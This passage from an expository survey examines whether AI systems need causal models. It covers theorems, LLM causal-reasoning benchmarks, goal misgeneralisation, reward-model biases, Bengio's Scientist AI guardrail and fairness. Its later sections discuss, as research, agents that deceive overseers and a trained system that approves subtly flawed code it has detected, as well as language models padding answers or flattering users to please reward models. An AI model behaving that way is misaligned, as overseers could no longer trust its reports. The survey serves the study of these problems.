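The proofs also have a more basic limit. They show only that an observer could recover a causal model from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses one. A printed table listing the right choice for every value of q would reveal the 0.9 just as well, but the table does not reason about pumps. The theorem therefore guarantees only implicit causal knowledge. This supports half of what Pearl claimed in 2018, since a sufficiently robust machine does need causal information, but it gives no reason to think that engineers must supply the graph.

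How much causal information an agent needs depends on what it has to adapt to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. They showed that an observer can use such an agent's choices to estimate the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The observer offers the agent two incompatible goals, roughly "this action will work at most k times in n tries" and "it will work more often than that", and notes which one it pursues. The estimates are more accurate for agents that can handle longer sequences of goals. The researchers also proved that the choices of an agent that only cares about the next step need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

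This is less than a full causal model. Suppose the state of the environment consists of the lamp and the pump. An agent can learn what each of its own actions does to the pair, and plan perfectly, without knowing which one drives the other. It would need to know that only if someone else started forcing one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that generalising to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than generalising to new goals. A system that can do thousands of tasks may therefore lack the knowledge it needs to keep working when the mechanisms around it change.

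*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) relaxes the assumptions further. The agent may act partly at random, may see only part of its environment, and needs low regret only on average across the tasks. If the agent sees the whole environment and its actions count as interventions, an observer can still approximately recover the effects of those actions. If it sees only part of the environment, simple bets on whether an event will happen reveal only whether the agent must treat the event as more or less likely than not. Comparing the same event with lotteries of different odds reveals the actual probability, much like varying the sure payment in the lamp example.

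Nayebi also proved that success on these goals generally does not require knowledge of counterfactuals. Even an agent that is perfect on all of them need not know what would have happened on a particular occasion had it acted differently. In Nayebi's account, tasks select only for the distinctions they test. For example, no payoff that depends only on the results of interventions can force an agent to tell the misreading sensor from the sticking pump.

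### Recall and reasoning in language models

Nobody has tested a language model on every local intervention in its environment, so the theorems do not establish what causal knowledge these models have. Researchers have mostly graded the models' answers to causal questions.

The current debate started with the results in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023). In one test, GPT-4 had to say which of two real variables, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. It was right 97 per cent of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. It also scored 92 per cent on everyday counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if somebody had not opened a box. The comparison with earlier methods was uneven, because they had to infer the direction from statistical patterns in columns of numbers, whereas GPT-4 was given the names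 of the variables.

Kıcıman and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the benchmarks. They gave the models partial entries from the collection of pairs, and the models completed enough of them to show that the collection was in their training data. But the models also did well on questions written after their training ended, so the researchers concluded that memorising datasets could not explain all of the models' performance. The researchers also reported failures that were hard to predict.

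A model can correctly answer that temperature depends on altitude without having seen the test, because this is also in geography textbooks. Zečević, Willig and colleagues start from this point in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is because its training text contained causal facts and it learned correlations between the statements of those facts. For example, "altitude" tends to appear as a cause in sentences where "temperature" appears as an effect. The model can repeat this without being able to work out a causal relation that nobody has written down. Pearl later used the phrase "a salad of associations" for much the same idea.

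A model that can only recite causal facts still has implicit causal knowledge, which may be enough for many purposes. But if the conjecture is right, this knowledge does not extend to new cases, so models should fail on problems about invented variables, which they cannot solve from memory. Results on two benchmarks from 2023 seemed to support this prediction.

The first benchmark, Corr2Cause, was introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* by Jin, Liu and colleagues. Each problem describes which of several lettered variables correlate, and under what conditions, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. Seventeen language models did little better than chance. Further training on such problems helped, but the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. The second, *CLadder*, by Jin, Chen and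 colleagues, has about 10,000 questions covering all three levels of Pearl's ladder. GPT-4 answered 62 per cent correctly, or 70 per cent with a prompt that led it through the formal steps. Most of the questions need a yes or a no, so guessing would get about half of those right.

Those low scores from 2023 no longer describe what models can do. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), an October re-examination of CLadder, reports an average of 92.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 69.7 per cent in its weakest category. The same study examined the code that generates CLadder's questions and found regularities at three levels that could let a model guess the answers without causal reasoning, so the high scores do not prove that models reason causally.

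CLadder also tests a fairly narrow ability, because each question supplies the causal structure and the numbers needed for the answer, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. A language model that answers correctly has done something useful by applying an explicit causal model written into the prompt, but it has not had to discover one.

### Newer tests

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out recall by choosing causal links that make sense only in context. They took cause-and-effect pairs from annotated passages and kept a pair only if three strong models all found no causal link when given the two events without the passage. This and other filters removed over 90 per cent of the candidates. The benchmark has 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. For a hospital report about a blocked artery, the questions might ask what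 caused the lack of blood flow, what a procedure to clear the artery would do, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

| Accuracy without worked examples (per cent) | Finding the cause | Predicting an intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |

The scores fall from left to right, in the order of Pearl's ladder. Li and colleagues found that on the easiest questions the models tended to choose facts that were true but irrelevant, while on the harder ones they strayed from what the passage said. Some of the decline may reflect less certain answer keys, because the answers in the first column come from the original annotations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted those for the other two and people then corrected them. The first column also measures reading more than causal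 inference, since the passage often states the cause outright.

Open-ended questions are harder to grade. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Half of each score depends on how well the answer covers a list of expected points. For the other half, GPT-5.4 turned each answer into a graph, with an arrow for each causal claim, and then judged whether the text supported each arrow. Because GPT-5.4 also drew the arrows, some of the unsupported ones may be its own errors, and a claim the text supports may still be false. The scores are better evidence that models leave gaps in long causal explanations than of how well they understand causes.

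Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *CausalDS* (2026), which tests causal reasoning in agents that analyse data, covers newer systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. Astra came first in one of its rankings but fourth in another, which GLM 5.3 led. When the order changes this much between sets of tasks, it makes little sense to treat a model's causal ability as a single quantity.

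### Choosing experiments

Scientists usually find out what causes what by running experiments, and models can now do this too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested 20 models on eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

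Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human run.

Each of these experiments is an intervention, because the model changes a training method and sees what happens. A system with some idea of what a change will do can more easily choose good experiments, and Opus 5.5 evidently chose well. But a system can score highly without knowing why a change worked. It can make a lot of progress by trying many settings and keeping the best, and Jaffe and Sherburn attribute most of the progress on their tasks to better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. Among 540 final submissions by models, they found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't produce one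 either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from the experts.

Some of the experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at the part of the work that most resembles causal inference. In the strongest human runs, the expert measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually tested one change at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement.

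Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the earlier results in the same run. This tests causal knowledge more directly, and it is roughly what Pearl said in 2018 that learning machines could not do. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows, so they know something about the effects of new changes, but far from everything.

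Unlike the machine scientist in Pearl's proposed test, the models in TasteVal could use the internet and whatever they had absorbed from years of published machine-learning research. Their results therefore cannot show how much of this knowledge they could have worked out from experiments alone.

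## Whether safe and fair AI needs causal models

A system can keep its accuracy in new conditions and still pursue the wrong goal, mislead its users or treat people unfairly. Some researchers think causal models would help with these problems too. Their evidence includes small experiments in which a system learned something its designers did not intend.

### The brake light

Suppose a neural network learns to drive by imitating recordings of a human driver. The recordings show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit the recordings very well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard drives better, because it has to respond to the pedestrians themselves.

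*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses the car only as an illustration. Its experiments covered five simple control tasks, including the video game Pong. Some imitators were given the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous action is a good clue to the next. In Pong, the networks given this number predicted the expert's recorded moves better than the others did, but scored lower when they played. The paper also cites another team's driving simulation. An imitator given the car's recent path matched the recordings more closely than one without it, yet covered little more than half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

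Switching on the brake light by hand would expose the mistake, because the human driver would carry on driving, which shows that the light does not cause the braking. De Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. Each input either influences the expert's action or doesn't, so n inputs allow 2ⁿ causal graphs, which is over a billion for the 30 variables they extracted from each Pong image. They trained a single network to handle all of these graphs by hiding random subsets of the inputs and indicating which ones were hidden. Then they ran the network on games with different subsets and used the total score of each game to estimate how much each input contributed. The procedure kept the ball and paddles and dropped the printed number, and the network then played about as well as one that had never seen the number.

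The list of inputs it keeps is a small explicit causal model. With this model, learning to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, took a few dozen practice runs. A standard imitation method without a causal graph needed about 1,500 to do as well, and on the video games it never beat chance. But both methods learned by acting and seeing what happened, which the original imitators could not do. The researchers had also planted the misleading clue themselves, and they tested their remedy only in these simplified settings.

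### The coin at the end of the level

Systems that learn by acting can make a related mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging skilfully. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

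In training, touching the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together, so the agent could not have learned that only the coin causes the reward. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this apparent misunderstanding of cause and effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Moving the coin is an intervention on its position, but the level designers made that intervention, and the agents then learned through ordinary training without a causal graph.

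However, the variation has to separate the goal from the features that usually accompany it. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout, but the coin was still always at the end. In a maze where the target was always near one corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the researchers varied the target's position over quite a large area. As with altered copies of images, designers have to suspect a particular confusion before they can prevent it, which is much easier in a game than in a system that answers questions on any subject.

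In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. An agent could have a perfect causal model of the maze and still have no way to tell whether its designers cared about colour or shape.

### Reward models

Modern language models can go wrong in the same way. Developers often train them with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. If people tend to prefer the longer answer because it contains more useful facts, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will learn to pad its answers.

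In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a causal remedy called Crome. They start from a graph in which some attributes of an answer, such as accuracy and relevance, determine its quality, while others, such as length and formatting, merely tend to correlate with it. A language model lists the attributes that matter for each question, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It is also trained to score pairs of answers equally when they are attached to an unrelated question, because neither answer is useful for that question and differences in length or style should not affect the score.

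One base model picked the better of two answers 87.8 per cent of the time when trained with Crome, compared with 82.5 per cent with an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons and 81.2 per cent with ordinary training. The largest gain was on safety questions. Crome also did better than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. But with another base model, Crome scored lower than the earlier method on difficult conversations, at 61.7 per cent compared with 64.8 per cent.

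This is better evidence for causal ideas than most of the image benchmarks provided. However, the causal graph guided only data preparation, and the finished reward model doesn't contain one. The judgement about which attributes matter came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model with no explicit causal model added. Here, the language model's implicit causal knowledge improved the training of the reward model.

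Attributes also don't divide into causes of quality and mere accompaniments as neatly as the graph suggests. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of the link between length and reward is genuine, because extra words sometimes add information. Agreement with the user is similar. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), altering a reward model's internal activity could not reduce its preference for agreeing with users' mistakes without also reducing its preference for agreeing when they were right, or causing other damage. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) nevertheless reports better training results from a reward model that separates the two kinds of attribute internally and treats length and flattery as irrelevant to quality, so even a roughly right separation can evidently be useful.

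### From System 2 to Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has made the most ambitious proposal for using causal models in AI safety. His interest in them began with robustness. In a 2019 lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, he borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning. He argued that deep learning was good at the fast kind, and that the slow kind would need knowledge of causes to handle unfamiliar situations. He also co-authored Schölkopf and colleagues' review of causal representation learning.

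By 2025 Bengio was mainly worried about losing control of AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger comes from systems that combine great intelligence with agency, the ability to act in pursuit of goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

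LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the idea, published a formal version the next year. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), each theory is a causal model written as a program, and its variables are true-or-false statements such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A network called the Predictor answers questions with probabilities. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which here means the combined answer of all the causal models, weighted by how plausible each one is to begin with and how well it explains the data.

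Causal models help separate what is true from what people say. A language model trained on ordinary text learns what people would say. The LawZero design instead records most text in its data as an event in which a certain author asserted X on a certain date. The truth of X is then a hidden variable that may explain why many people asserted it. This lets the Predictor predict whether X is true, separately from whether someone would say so.

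The other use of causal models is to forecast the effects of an answer. The Predictor treats the release of its own answer as an intervention. The guardrail withholds the answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of a human-specified harm H by at least a threshold α. For example, if the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 after silence and 2 in 1,000 after the answer, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a system with α = 0.5 would withhold the answer. Correlations alone would be misleading here, since first-aid advice often accompanies harm even though it helps prevent it.

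### What the safety theorem assumes

The most important safety condition is that training must not reward the Predictor, or select between versions of it, based on the effects of its answers in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world outcomes. The Predictor may forecast consequences, but its training gives it no direct incentive to prefer some over others. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance and prove that their ideal target, the posterior, satisfies a formal version of it.

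A real Predictor will fall short of that ideal, and its errors might be dangerous. The main theorem bounds the probability that it is dangerous at any point in training:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

All possible Predictors can be grouped into bands by how far they are from the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in any band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

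The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the theorem's usefulness depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can compute either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a disaster happens only if a mental-health chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors in neural networks are often far from independent, and one mistaken belief about what harms vulnerable people could produce all 10,000. They acknowledge in an appendix that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where Predictors can vary a lot with little change in training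 loss.

They argue that C is small because no direct training signal favours dangerous Predictors. This is plausible but not part of the proof. The guarantee measures danger by the ideal posterior's forecasts, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. It also excludes misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

The paper describes a design, not a working system. Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for the step that turns raw text into attributed claims, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work. They cite an early implementation of one component, a 2022 method by Deleu and colleagues for sampling causal graphs according to their posterior probability.

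Because the Predictor is a neural network, even a finished version might represent causal knowledge only implicitly. A companion network, the Explainer, proposes the hidden facts behind an answer and can link them in a graph that people could inspect. The bound does not require the Predictor to store such a graph. Causal models define what it means for an answer to cause harm, while the claim that the Predictor has no goals of its own is based on how people train it.

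### Good models and bad goals

Causal knowledge makes a system more capable, whatever its goal. An agent that wanted to deceive its overseers would need a good model of what they notice, and would deceive them more effectively as that model improved. Richens and Everitt prove that sufficiently robust agents must have learned a causal model, but their theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't show that the goal is safe.

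*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things that the people asking cannot check. It distinguishes the true causal model of the environment from the agent's own model. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's model. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to train honesty.

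Training a system only on cases that people can judge may not make it reliable on cases they can't. Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using only code that they can judge perfectly. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineers would conclude. Both policies would get perfect scores in training. But if the code had a flaw too subtle for the engineers to find, a system that learned the second policy would approve it even after detecting the flaw.

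Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favour any one of the agents that are equally capable in training, it may produce this second kind of agent, even if the evaluators never make a mistake. They also prove that if the evaluators make mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that maximises its reward under all conditions will be dishonest. Neither result depends on a defect in the agent's knowledge of the world. The dishonest agent needs a good causal model, because it has to work out what the evaluators will believe.

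The first of these theorems shows only that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. It does not rule out methods that favour honest agents for some other reason, or that look inside the network instead of judging only its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. The LawZero design tries to favour honesty by requiring that, whenever a source asserts X, the possible explanations include X being true. Bengio and colleagues expect the intended meaning to prevail because a single fact can explain statements from many authors and in many languages. But they present this as an assumption to test, and acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

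The essayist Gwern Branwen made a more practical criticism before Scientist AI was proposed, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that systems which only answer questions will lose out to agents, because agents can act without waiting for a human and learn faster by choosing which data to collect and which calculations to run. If so, the main use of a Scientist AI would be to supervise agents, and the theorem does not establish that the combined system is safe.

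### Fairness

In fairness, the causal model is part of the definition. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a prediction Ŷ, a protected attribute A such as race, and other features X, this means

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

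for every y and every alternative group a′. Suppose a bank scores a Black applicant partly by postcode, and segregation has influenced where she lives. The counterfactual calculation changes her race in the equations, works out her postcode again and recomputes the score. If the score changes, the bank's model is unfair to her.

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that causal diagrams misdescribe social roles and treatment when they show them as effects of sex or race. On their view, these roles and treatment are part of what it is to be a woman or to be Black in a given society, so there is no clear sense in which someone could change a person's sex or race and hold the rest of the person fixed.

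Satisfying the criteria can also lead to worse decisions. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences* that for decision rules satisfying the main causal definitions of fairness, there is almost always an available alternative that everyone concerned would prefer. In their example of university admissions, the alternative is better for anyone who values both academic preparation and diversity. One prominent definition requires a university to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

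The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends causal analysis in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022). He points out that experiments on discrimination usually change a signal of race, such as the name on a job application, rather than race itself. This answers part of the objection, because an auditor needs no causal model of society to send a lender applications that differ only in the name. But such an audit would not detect the effect of the postcode, which counterfactual fairness can detect only with the disputed graph.
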